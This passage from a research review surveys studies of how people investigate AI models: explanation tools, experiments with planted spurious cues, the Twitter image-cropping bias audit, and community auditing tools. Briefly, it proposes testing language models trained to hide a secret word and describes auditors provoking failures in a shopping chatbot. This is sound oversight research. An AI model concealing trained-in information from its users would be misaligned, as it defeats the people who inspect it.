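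An interface could do the same for the radiologist. It could ask what else might explain the high scores, rather than whether the classifier uses the marker. It could then request a prediction for each explanation, because alternatives help only if the evidence differs between them. If she enters 90% for the marker and 85% for the disease, the software could warn her that a marked X-ray will hardly distinguish them and suggest erasing the marker. None of these studies tried this with a model. *HIVE* gives a reason for caution, because its participants had four alternatives and still did little better than guessing when the classifier was wrong.

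Familiar situations can also help people choose the right test. Klayman and Ha describe a card puzzle in which people have to check whether a vowel on one side always means an even number on the other. Most turn over the vowel and the even number, but they should turn over the odd number instead of the even one, because only an odd number with a vowel behind it would break the rule. When the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 19, many more people correctly check the beer drinkers and those who are under age. The radiologist might do better with a request such as "find a patient with a wire but no marker" than with general advice to look for disconfirming evidence.

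Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a larger change called *evaluative AI*. The software would show people evidence for and against each hypothesis they are considering, instead of recommending an answer and justifying it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *Towards the New XAI*. People made more accurate decisions with it than with a recommendation and its explanation. They relied less on wrong suggestions, but slightly more often failed to rely on the model when it was right. This is encouraging, but the hypotheses were about the case at hand, such as which diagnosis is correct. To test a hypothesis about the model, the software would have to show the X-rays on which erasing the marker changed the model's prediction beside those on which it didn't. That seems feasible, but it would be a different tool and would need to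 be tested separately.

Seeing evidence for and against one hypothesis doesn't help users with hypotheses they never thought of. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) presents Weaver, a tool for this problem. Weaver uses a language model to generate a network of concepts related to the task, then recommends some that the tester may have missed. In a user study, both experts and non-experts found more concepts worth testing, and a wider variety of them, when they used Weaver. Together they found over 200 inputs on which ChatGPT misjudged a text's position on an issue. This supports using outside suggestions to choose what to test. However, the study didn't count false conclusions, and testing more concepts also produces more chance findings.

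A tool could also guide the whole investigation. The closest parallel is in science teaching, where students experiment with a computer simulation to work out its rules. *Scientific Discovery Learning with Computer Simulations of Conceptual Domains* (de Jong and van Joolingen, 1998) reviews this research. Students had trouble at every stage, from stating a testable hypothesis to designing an experiment that could decide it and interpreting the results. Giving students specific assignments, providing background information when they needed it, and starting with a simplified simulation all looked promising. The review found too little evidence for a general conclusion about tools that help students phrase hypotheses or make predictions.

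Assignments might suit the radiologist too. Before letting her record a conclusion, the software could require her to find three X-rays with a high score and no marker, then three with a marker and an ordinary score. But students in these studies were learning rules that their teachers already knew, so the teachers could tell which experiments would be instructive. The vendor doesn't know what the classifier has learned, so it would have to base its assignments on a list of features likely to mislead the classifier, such as markers, wires and grain. The radiologist would need a way to add her own.

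Users get no feedback in nearly all of these situations. The employment counsellors never learned which of their assessments were wrong, and Wan and colleagues propose telling them. In *HIVE*, participants rated their understanding of the explanations at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after seeing their score. A vendor could provide similar feedback by letting users practise on a classifier with a planted cue. The radiologist would test the classifier, commit to a conclusion, and then find out what it had learned.

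## Whether users reach true conclusions when the answer is known

Researchers can use a classifier with a planted cue to test a tool as well as to train its users. If they know what the model has learned, they can have users investigate it, then count how many of the users' conclusions are true. Such a *known-answer study* takes more work than asking people in a questionnaire whether they found the tool helpful or now trust the model more.

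### What ratings leave out

People will even rate explanations they have never seen. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. They all then completed a questionnaire about the quality of the explanations, including how well they had helped with understanding causes. Scores range from 0 to 1, with 0.68 considered average. Participants who used the accurate version of the model without explanations gave a score of 0.74, as did some groups that had explanations. Furby and colleagues think the scores may be similar because each person used only one version and couldn't compare it with the others.

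Trust is no better as a measure. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) point out that it depends on many things an experimenter can't easily control. They also chose not to ask participants whether a model was fit for use, because people in their pilot studies approved a model even when they knew it was biased. Approval therefore doesn't show whether a user noticed the bias.

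### Building a study with a known answer

To know the answer in advance, researchers usually train a network on data in which a chosen cue predicts the right label, as Kim and colleagues did with their captions. The network may still not use the cue if something else predicts the label better, so the researchers change only the cue in many pictures and count how often the network's prediction changes.

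Participants then investigate the model and commit to a conclusion. The scoring has to count false alarms, because a person who calls every feature relevant will never miss a planted cue. The study also needs a comparison group that works with something simpler, such as ordinary example pictures. Without this group, a result of 80% correct conclusions could mean that the tool is good or that the cue is obvious.

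Researchers can also start with an ordinary model, let people form hypotheses about it, and then test each hypothesis on many pictures. This avoids artificial cues, but researchers can count only how many hypotheses were true, not how many faults people missed, because nobody has a complete list of the model's faults.

### Two animals made of blocks

Sixt and colleagues generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. They differ in the position of one pair of legs, which is closer to the middle of the body in a Peeky. People can learn the difference within minutes and have no prior beliefs about the animals.

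For a narrow range of leg positions, a picture was equally likely to show either animal. The researchers made Stretchies in this range more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a network could improve its accuracy by using colour. Colour was random when the legs were clearly in one position or the other, which made the pattern hard to see. Peekies with clear leg positions had mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies with clear leg positions had mostly round ones, but shape did not help identify the animal in ambiguous pictures. Background colour and posture had no connection with the type of animal.

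The network classified 96.7% of test pictures correctly. To verify what it had learned, the team changed one attribute at a time. Changing the leg position flipped the network's answer in 41.7% of cases, changing the colour in 7.1% and changing the block shape in 3.9%. Changing the animal's posture by bending it flipped the answer in 3.6% of cases, but in no consistent direction. A straight-line relationship with the attribute explained 93% of the variation in score changes for leg position, 75% for colour and 31% for shape, but less than 1% for background and posture. The team therefore counted only leg position, colour and shape as relevant.

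The study recruited 240 people with academic degrees through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and showed each one of three displays. The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the network's score from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. Anyone who can see a model's scores could make such a grid.

The second display showed *counterfactuals*, altered pictures that get a different score. The team used a network that can also run backwards, from activations to a picture. The software shifted an animal's activations in the direction that changes the score and drew the result, so each row showed one animal gradually turning into the other.

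For the third display, an algorithm split the activations of a middle layer into ten components. The display showed the five that correlated best with the score, presenting them as concepts through example pictures with highlighted regions.

Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the system, and earned a £0.40 bonus for each correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

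| Attribute | Correct answer | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Users of the concept display scored below the 60% they would have got by answering "relevant" every time. More of them called the background relevant (81%) than the legs (46%). Many expected the software to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, but it often highlighted the whole animal. Colour and shape also occupy the same pixels, so highlighting can't separate them.

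This is evidence against showing people concepts found by an algorithm, as ConceptExplainer does. It is weaker evidence against TCAV, where the user chooses the concept. The components also correlated only weakly with the network's score (0.21 to 0.34), so even people who interpreted them perfectly might not have learned what the network used.

The counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted pictures overall (p = 0.44). They helped people find the colour cue, but they also misled some people about the background. Its colour shifted slightly as the animal changed, about a tenth as much as the animal's own colour, and 12 of the 21 participants who mentioned this shift wrongly concluded that the background mattered.

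The written answers suggest why participants had trouble with colour when they used the sorted pictures. Some expected every picture to fit the pattern, so a few blue Stretchies convinced them that colour was irrelevant. Most people who reasoned this way missed the cue. Those who thought in terms of "more likely" coped better with the exceptions.

These results come from careful participants. The team excluded 145 people during the study, many for failing comprehension tests. It then excluded 48 of the 240 who finished, because their written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. Results also varied between samples. In an earlier study with the sorted pictures, 74% of 43 participants were right about block shape, compared with 93% in the main study.

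### When a description fits the pictures but not the model

The block animals had only a few attributes, and the questions named them. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked people to put into words their own hypotheses about a model that detected objects in everyday photographs. The researchers did not plant any patterns in the model for people to find.

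The researchers tested two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, that search a model's results for *slices*, groups of similar inputs on which the model often fails. Each algorithm supplied 20 slices, covering photos of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For comparison, they also made 20 groups by picking failures at random.

The participants, 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning, each looked at 12 groups of 20 photos. For each group, they described the kind of photo on which the model did badly, marked the photos that fitted the description, and rated how hard the description had been to write. This produced 180 hypotheses.

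To score a hypothesis, the researchers searched the photos of the same object for up to 40 that matched the description. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photos of that object in general. For 44 hypotheses, they couldn't find the 15 matching photos they required. About half of the other 136 were correct. The rate was 35% for random failures, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino, and only the difference between Domino and random failures was statistically significant. These percentages are less certain than they would be with 136 independent hypotheses, because the hypotheses came from just 15 people.

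Participants rated the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot about equally easy to describe, and easier than the random failures. A company with only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer Domino and might have concluded that PlaneSpot worked too.

Hypotheses that matched more of the photos weren't more likely to be correct either. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos in a slice, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two algorithms.

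The way the algorithms choose photos can explain this. Suppose a model detects the train in 70% of all train photos, and also in 70% of the 200 that show snow. It misses 60 snowy trains. An algorithm that looks for similar failures may put 20 of these together in a slice, and anyone who sees them will say that the model has trouble with snow. The description fits all 20 photos, but the model does no worse in snow than elsewhere. People can't see this from the slice because it leaves out the 140 snowy trains the model detected.

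Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should look for counter-evidence, such as photos that match the user's description but that the model got right. Several participants asked to see more than the 20 photos. An interface could retrieve matching photos as soon as the user types a description and report the model's accuracy on all of them.

Participants also drew different conclusions from the same photos. Three people saw each slice, and all three wrote equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms. For 30%, all three disagreed. Several hypotheses about one slice can be correct, since a model may do badly on both snowy trains and distant ones. But if only one person looks at each slice, the list of suspected faults will depend partly on who that person is.

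### Cues that nobody suspects

A slice at least draws attention to pictures that the model gets wrong. But a model that relies on a spurious cue can still answer correctly, so users may have no failure to notice. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanations can reveal such a cue to someone who isn't looking for it.

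In one experiment, researchers trained networks to estimate a child's age group from an X-ray of the hand. They added a visual cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the pre-puberty training X-rays. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other X-rays changed the answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. In a normal network, this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

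TCAV could detect reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers supplied examples of them, but it failed to detect the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the six parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, the scores of the two kinds of network did not differ significantly. That is weak evidence that the scores were the same, but it illustrates a basic limitation of TCAV, which is that it gives no score for a concept that nobody thought of.

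Letting an algorithm propose the concepts would not have solved the problem. When the researchers cut up the images as ACE does, the tag came out as a separate piece in only 25% of the examples. The method didn't work for stripes or blur.

Saliency maps had the opposite fault. The researchers compared them with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag, depending on the type of map, but it was still 0.46 to 0.61 for normal networks. A user who already suspects the tag may therefore see it highlighted and take that as confirmation, even though the network ignores it.

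*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) more optimistically argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. But an explanation can contain a trace of a cue that a person would not notice, so a study with people is still necessary.

Adebayo and colleagues ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had little or no familiarity with machine learning. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them about possible spurious cues. The table shows median ratings, where "spurious" means that the model relied on a planted cue.

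| What participants saw | Not told, normal model | Not told, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that only TCAV users who had been told about possible cues clearly rejected the spurious model. The medians fit this, since the only one below the middle of the scale is 2.

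They also fit a less favourable reading of the TCAV result. The warning lowered TCAV users' rating of the spurious model from 3 to 2, but it also lowered their rating of the normal model from 4 to 3, so the gap between the two stayed at one point. The warning may have made people more suspicious of any model without making them better at telling which one had the fault.

Participants who knew nothing about possible cues rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one when they saw saliency maps or TCAV scores. They may have noticed something wrong, but a rating can't show whether they had found the cue. It is also risky to read much into small differences between medians. Participants who were warned but saw only predictions preferred the spurious model, perhaps by chance or because its predictions looked better.

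### Is it easier to check a suspicion than to discover a cue?

Users are likely to reach true conclusions more often when they check a named cue than when they have to discover one. Checking a named cue takes one well-designed comparison. To discover a cue, a user first has to think of it or notice it among many other features, and each wrong candidate she tests could produce a false positive.

*How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022) has the most direct observations of people trying to discover the cues a model uses. The researchers gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour with a classifier of ten bird species and asked whether it was ready for use. They had planted several faults in the training data. For example, every training picture of a gila woodpecker included a cactus, but some of the test pictures didn't,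 so the classifier visibly failed on them. Hooded mergansers appeared on water in both the training and the test pictures, so the classifier recognised them correctly for the wrong reason.

The interface combined SECA, the query system from the team's earlier work, with saliency maps, a table of the classifier's errors and a wiki about the birds. Participants found 3.5 faults on average, along with ways to correct them, and the most successful found seven. But they mostly looked for faults behind visible errors. They didn't consider the cues behind correct answers unless the researchers prompted them, though some came across such a cue while investigating an error.

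Five participants searched SECA's list for suspicious features and quickly noticed "cactus" and "water". Such a list makes discovery more like checking, because the user only has to recognise that water is a bad reason to call a bird a merganser. This works only if an annotator has written the word down and the user knows enough about the subject to see the problem.

The count of 3.5 includes both independent and assisted discoveries, because the researchers let people explore freely and then discussed four particular failures with them. They also left out of their charts three experienced participants who had each found fewer than two faults. Above all, nobody worked without the interface, so the study can't show how many of the faults a practitioner would have found just by looking through the pictures. It also can't show how an end user would do, since even participants new to image classifiers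 had experience with machine learning, and several of them didn't know where to start.

The evidence for a difference between checking a hypothesis and discovering one is stronger for methods than for people. TCAV is designed to test concepts that someone supplies. The practitioners' need for nudging suggests a similar difference for people, but the ratings of the dog classifier are ambiguous. Checking isn't reliable either. Sixt and colleagues told their participants exactly which attributes to consider, but with the sorted pictures only 59% were right about colour, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

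A study could settle the question by giving all participants the same tool and randomly assigning them to one of two tasks. Half would say whether the model uses a named cue, and the other half would name any cue they could find. Some participants in each group would need to get a normal model, so that the researchers could tell whether people were detecting a real cue or were just suspicious in general.

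### A smartwatch on a bottle

People with little knowledge of AI can devise good tests by themselves. Wang and An (2021), in *Explainability via Interactivity?*, gave 30 industrial design students a phone app that classifies whatever the camera is pointed at. The app shows the three most likely answers and highlights the parts of the picture that contributed to each. The students used it on objects around them, and three gave in-depth interviews.

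One student, Sam, wanted to know why the classifier recognised his smartwatch as a digital watch. He photographed it on his wrist with the screen on, and the classifier labelled it a digital watch with 82.3% confidence. When he dimmed the screen, confidence fell to 29.1%. He then took the watch off, and the classifier labelled it a remote control. He suspected that any arm-shaped object would work in place of his wrist, so he strapped the watch around a bottle, and the classifier again labelled it a digital watch.

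These tests are close to a series of minimal pairs, and the bottle tested a prediction that could have failed. They don't quite establish his explanation, because a bottle also holds the strap in a loop, and the classifier may respond to the strap's shape instead of what is inside it. He also took one photo for each condition, so small differences in angle or light could have mattered. Another student, Ada, made a broader claim from less evidence. When the classifier recognised her suitcase from the front but called it a forklift from the side, she concluded that it "doesn't seem to understand perspective".

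Wang and An didn't check whether any of these conclusions were true, and the students chose which examples to share. The study shows that some design students will run experiments if a tool makes it easy, but not how many would, or how often they would be right. The researchers could have checked the claims afterwards, because the classifier, MobileNet, is freely available. For example, a hundred photos of watches on and off wrists would have been a fair test of Sam's idea.

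| Study | Participants | Model | What the researchers knew | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixt and colleagues | 240 people with degrees, 192 of them analysed | Classifier of two block animals | Which of five attributes mattered | Pictures sorted by score | 81% correct with the baseline, 85% with counterfactuals, 32% with concepts |
| Johnson and colleagues | 15 computer science students | Detector of everyday objects | Accuracy on photos matching each hypothesis | Random failures | 35% correct with the baseline, 49% with PlaneSpot, 73% with Domino |
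| Adebayo and colleagues | 200 people with mixed experience | Classifier of dog breeds | Whether the model relied on a planted cue | Predictions only | Median rating below 3 only for TCAV users told of possible cues |
| Balayn and colleagues | 18 machine-learning practitioners | Classifier of ten bird species | Which faults the training data contained | None | 3.5 faults found on average, some with help |
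| Wang and An | 30 design students, 3 interviewed | MobileNet | Nothing about the students' claims | None | Examples of experiments, not scored |

### The missing test for language models

All five studies used image classifiers. The recent trials of PatchLens and Neural Transparency had people without AI training work with language models, but neither trial scored their conclusions against a planted cue. González and colleagues came closer with their strange question-answering model, but they measured whether people could predict its answers, not whether people could describe its rule.

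Researchers already have suitable models for such a study, including the secret-word models that Karvonen and colleagues used to test their activation oracles. Lay users could talk to one of these, with or without a tool for inspecting its internals, and report what they think it was trained to hide. Some would need to use an unaltered model, because people who expect a secret will probably report one even when there is none.

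Scoring the answers would be harder than with block animals. Training a language model to hint at a word may change its behaviour in other ways, such as making its answers shorter or more playful. A participant who reported such a change would be right about the model, even though that change wasn't the planted answer. So the researchers would need to test unexpected claims on new prompts before counting them as false.

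## When users investigate deployed systems

People who test a product on their own initiative have no researcher to score their conclusions. They see only the product's outputs, so they can test only behavioural hypotheses. An *algorithm audit* is a series of queries sent to a system to infer how it behaves and whom it affects. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes cases in which ordinary users came together without an organiser to form and test hypotheses about bias, which researchers call *everyday algorithm auditing*. One such audit, of photo previews on Twitter (now X), is unusually well documented because the company later measured what its users had suspected.

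### Two faces in one picture

In 2018, Twitter began using a model to crop large photos for the timeline. The model had learned from eye-tracking data to predict how likely people were to look at each point in a photo. The software then cropped the photo around the highest-scoring point.

In September 2020, users posted pictures of a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person, placed far enough apart that the preview could show only one of them. The best-known example had portraits of Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell with a white gap between them, and the preview showed McConnell.

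A post like this shows that the software cropped Obama out of that picture, and anyone could upload the picture to check. It doesn't show why, because the two portraits differ in clothing, expression and lighting as well as skin colour. It also doesn't show how often the same thing happens with other pictures, as one user pointed out at the time.

Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane later ran the picture through two competing systems (*Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*). Google's would have shown Obama, and Apple's would have focused on McConnell's red tie. Someone who judged Google's system by this one picture might have accused it of the opposite bias.

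A more systematic test, which also appeared within days, ran 92 trials using the Chicago Face Database, a standard set of portraits. The software favoured the white person in 40 trials and the Black person in 52. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about one time in four. VentureBeat's *Apparent racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm* reported that Vinay Prabhu, a researcher on algorithmic bias, was reconsidering a larger test because people were already citing the 40 to 52 result as proof that the algorithm wasn't racist. The result couldn't prove that, because with only 92 trials, the true share of crops favouring white people could have been anywhere from about 33% to 54%.

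### What Twitter measured

Twitter had tested for this bias before launch, according to its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). The company compared several pairs of groups, including white and Black people and men and women, in 200 trials per pair, and found no bias. But if a model favours white faces 54% of the time, 200 trials will give a significant result less than one time in five. The company's experts had already considered racial bias, so the users' contribution on race was to make the company repeat a test that had been too small.

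Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra did the new analysis as Twitter employees and reported it in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They used celebrity photos from Wikidata, a public database, of 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men. For each comparison, they drew one photo at random from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times. The table combines their figures with those in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021).

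| Comparison | Group favoured | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

The users were right that the software favoured white faces, though it still chose the Black person in 46% of pairs. According to Twitter, people had also reported cases in which it favoured men over women, but the analysis found that in these photos it favoured women, and by a larger margin than it favoured white people.

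Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of 1 percentage point, but this covers only the random choice of pairs. In each comparison that included white women, the same 213 photos appeared about 47 times each, and other photos could have given different figures. If every photo had a fixed score and the higher score always won, the choice of photos would add a margin of almost 3 points for white and Black men and about 4.5 for white and Black women. By that standard, the 52% for men could be due to chance, but the 57% for women probably isn't.

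The cause of the preference is less clear. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men became one for Black men, the preference for white women shrank, and the preference for women over men hardly changed. The race result therefore depended partly on what else was in the combined picture. Many of the photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out, and the researchers suggest that the model responded to contrast. They note that the 92-trial test used a white background and leaned the other way, but this is weak support because the lean could easily have been chance. They call their explanation speculative and add that it wouldn't excuse the disparity.

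Prabhu and his colleagues eventually ran a larger investigation of their own. In an interview with Computer Vision News (2022), Abeba Birhane said Twitter's and Apple's systems had favored white faces in a test with the Chicago Face Database. Google's result was inconclusive, partly because its system selected the white gap 20% of the time.

Twitter decided what to do before it had these figures. In October 2020, it promised to rely less on automatic cropping, and in May 2021 it began showing photos of standard proportions in full to all users. It said people should decide for themselves how to crop their pictures. Yee and colleagues also argue that equal percentages would not have been enough, because a crop can change the meaning of a post in ways that a model doesn't capture. Users didn't need statistics to support their complaint about control, and Twitter could act on that complaint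 most directly.

### Crops that missed the face

Some users also noticed previews that showed a woman's body and cut off her head. They suspected the model had learned a "male gaze" from the people whose eye movements were used to train it. To test this, Yee and colleagues picked 100 tall photos of women and 100 of men, all with more than one high-scoring region. In each group, at most three crops missed the head, and those focused on things like the number on a sports shirt. Twitter reported that it found no evidence of objectification.

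Prabhu and colleagues started from the pictures that users had complained about, most of which came from red-carpet events, where celebrities stand in front of a wall of logos. The team collected 336 full-length photos of women at such events and found that Twitter's software cropped 138 of them (41%) to the body instead of the face. The rate ranged from 19% to 79% across albums. Google's system failed to include the whole face in three of the photos, and Apple's included it in all of them.

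Both results can be true because they describe different kinds of photo. Twitter's sample better represents celebrity photos in general, while the red-carpet sample shows how badly the software did in the situation users had noticed. A company that checks a complaint on an average sample can miss a fault that is common in one setting and rare elsewhere.

The evidence supported the users' observation better than their explanation. In the examples that Prabhu and colleagues analysed, the highest-scoring point of a bad crop was on a logo or a fashion accessory, which suggests that the model was responding to lettering and other details rather than to women's bodies. The sample contained only women, so it can't show whether the model would have cropped out men's heads as often if they had stood in front of the same wall. The cause may matter little to the woman in the picture, and Yee and colleagues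 acknowledge that people who see such a crop don't know how the model works and may find it demeaning whatever produced it.

### Why users look where they do

Researchers have used interviews, diaries and workshops to study how people find harmful behaviour in the systems they use. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that users' own experiences of bias in society strongly influence what they test. For example, someone who has often seen people like herself left out of pictures will think to test whether a cropping algorithm crops them out. An engineer without that experience may not think of the test, or may consider 200 trials enough.

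Experience also determines what users don't test. The concerns that Yee and colleagues collected from Twitter were about skin tone and gender. In a preliminary comparison, they found that the model favoured Asian people over Black people 62% of the time and over white people 60% of the time, with a margin of 4 points. Those preferences are larger than the one that caused the protest. The researchers left them out of their main results because they had too few photos, so the figures may not hold up, but they suggest that public attention is a poor guide to where the largest differences are.

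Teenagers also have experience that expert teams lack. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) describes earlier research by Morales-Navarro and colleagues in which adolescents examined the limits of AI projects made by their classmates. The teenagers identified potentially harmful biases, thought critically about them, and came to understand AI's social and ethical effects better. A classmate's project is easier to investigate than a commercial product because the auditor can ask its maker what it learned from. The results therefore support using auditing to teach, and they make it plausible that teenagers would notice problems in the products they use, but they don't show how often teenagers' suspicions about those products would be correct.

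The strength of evidence a user needs depends on what she wants to do with it. *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems* (2024) contrasts formal audits, which often serve regulators and society at large, with everyday audits that help users understand and manage the algorithms around them. A person who suspects that a video app keeps showing her diet advice because she once watched a cooking video can change her habits after a few trials, because she loses little if she is wrong. If she accuses the company of targeting women with diet advice, she needs to know what the app shows to other people.

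### Extending one person's labels

Testing a claim about a whole system may require thousands of judgements, far more than one user has the patience to make. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) propose a way round this for communities without technical training. With their tool, IndieLabel, a user labels a small number of texts that a model has already rated. The tool then predicts her labels for the rest using *collaborative filtering*, the technique that recommends films based on what people with similar tastes have liked. The user can look for topics where her predicted labels differ from the model's ratings, collect examples and write up what she has found.

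An end-user audit lets one person lead an audit of an entire dataset and bring in a view of harm that the model's developers may not share. The main reason Lam and colleagues give for these audits is that experts' hypotheses no longer limit what an audit can discover.

However, the software compares the model with a prediction of the user's opinion, so errors in that prediction can look like faults in the model. Suppose the model labels 10,000 comments as either acceptable or offensive, and the user agrees with 9,000 of the labels. If the software predicts the user's labels correctly 85% of the time, whether or not she agrees with the model, it will find 850 of the 1,000 real disagreements. It will also report 1,350 false disagreements among the other 9,000 comments, so 61% of the 2,200 disagreements it reports will not be real.

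She can correct for this by labelling a random sample of the apparent disagreements herself before she reports anything. This check matters most for people with unusual views, because collaborative filtering learns from other people's labels and has the least relevant data when few others judge as the user does. These are also the views that this kind of audit is supposed to take into account.

### Dividing the work

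Users who find a problem still have to describe it in a way that a developer can act on. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a system to help them do this for text-to-image models. Users alternate between investigating (trying prompts and inspecting the images) and deliberating (reflecting on possible harms, reporting them, discussing them with others and verifying them). They can see worked examples and what other users have tried. In a field study lasting several weeks, users found subtle problems that others had overlooked. Industry practitioners considered the reports actionable and said they would like to include them in their regular evaluations. Their opinion is favourable, but showing that the reports improved a product would require a record of the changes they made.

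In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) adapted this process and added AI assistants. Their system tests a chatbot that recommends products to shoppers. One assistant suggests what to ask the chatbot, another points out possible failures in its replies, and a third drafts the report. The auditor chooses what to send, reads each reply, and decides whether something counts as a failure. For instance, if the chatbot claims that a herbal supplement helps control blood sugar, the second assistant can flag an unverified medical claim, which the auditor confirms or dismisses.

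Each of the study's 71 auditors worked both with and without the assistants. With help, the average success rate of their attempts to provoke a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of approaches. These rates don't measure how often ordinary shoppers would encounter a failure, because the auditors were trying to cause one.

The assistants' suggestions gave auditors new ideas but could also narrow what they tried next, and auditors often accepted the assistants' judgements and draft reports with few changes. A report submitted under a person's name may therefore consist mostly of an assistant's judgements. In this study, the assistants and the shopping chatbot also ran on models from the same family, Google's Gemini 2.5, so an assistant may be prone to the same mistakes as the chatbot and fail to flag them. The auditor is the only one likely to catch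 such mistakes, but she has to read the chatbot's reply before accepting the assistant's judgement.

Park and colleagues then showed the results to four practitioners who work on responsible AI. Besides a list of failures, the practitioners wanted to know which areas the audit had covered, how each finding had come about, and whether the same conversation would still produce the failure after a fix. They also wanted evidence of how well the AI assistants worked. The system's dashboard meets some of these needs. It displays unsuccessful attempts beside successful ones, so a practitioner can distinguish three failures in four attempts from three in four hundred. When the auditor and the assistant disagree about a reply, it shows both judgements.

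Four people can't represent the industry, but they asked for what the Twitter posts lacked. The company could learn from a screenshot of one crop that a problem might exist, but not how many pictures the user had tried before finding that one.

### Do many users' tests correct each other?

Combining results from many users cancels out some of their individual errors, but not all. For example, one user may pick photos with bright backgrounds and another photos with dark ones, or one may expect the algorithm to favour men and another women. If their errors are unrelated, the average of many users' results will be more accurate than most individual results.

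Errors that users share don't cancel. After the first posts about Twitter's cropping, people knew what to look for, and many probably chose pictures of the same kind. Statisticians can express the effect through the correlation ρ between the errors of any two users. The average of *n* users' results is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

users whose errors are unrelated. If ρ is 0.1, which is a weak correlation, 1,000 users are worth about ten. A million users would still be worth only ten.

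Sharing adds its own bias, because people are more likely to post a striking result than a dull one. Suppose 1,000 users each test one pair of faces. Half of those whose preview shows the white person post it, but only a tenth of those whose preview shows the Black person do. If the algorithm has no preference, users will post 250 previews showing the white person and 50 showing the Black person, so 83% of the posts will appear to show bias. If the algorithm favours white people 54% of the time, as Twitter's did, the figure will be 85%. If it favours Black people to the same extent, the figure will be 81%. Readers who see only the posts can hardly tell these three algorithms apart, however many posts they see.

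Discussion can counter this. The research on how users search found that making sense of results together was invaluable, and on Twitter a user objected that single examples prove little. Other people may suggest a rival explanation that the first user missed, such as a logo in the background. But discussion among people who already agree can make a weak suspicion look like common knowledge. None of these studies measured whether groups of users reach more true conclusions than the same people working separately, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

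One partial remedy is to collect ordinary uses of a system along with the striking ones. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a platform where community members share their real interactions with language models, what they were trying to do, and whether they thought it had worked. Because they include successes, a community can calculate how often its members report failure for a particular purpose, and compare groups. The results still depend on who contributes. Users also judge success themselves, so a person who believes a wrong answer will report that the model did well.

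Another remedy is to test a shared suspicion on fresh cases. An organiser can give volunteers randomly chosen pairs of photos and ask them to report every result, so that their expectations don't influence which photos are tested or which results count. An 80% chance of detecting a 54% preference would require about 1,200 pairs, with no photo appearing twice. That is too many for one person to test in an evening, but 60 people could test 20 pairs each.

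Even a well-organised group has to work quickly, because companies change their products without notice. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, cites a 2025 paper by Mosnar and colleagues that re-examined earlier TikTok audits and has the phrase "poor reproducibility and short-term validity" in its title. A user's report is therefore more useful if it includes the date, the exact input and, where the product shows it, the version. Nobody has been able to repeat the original cropping test by posting an ordinary photo on Twitter since May 2021, but researchers can still run it because the company published the code.
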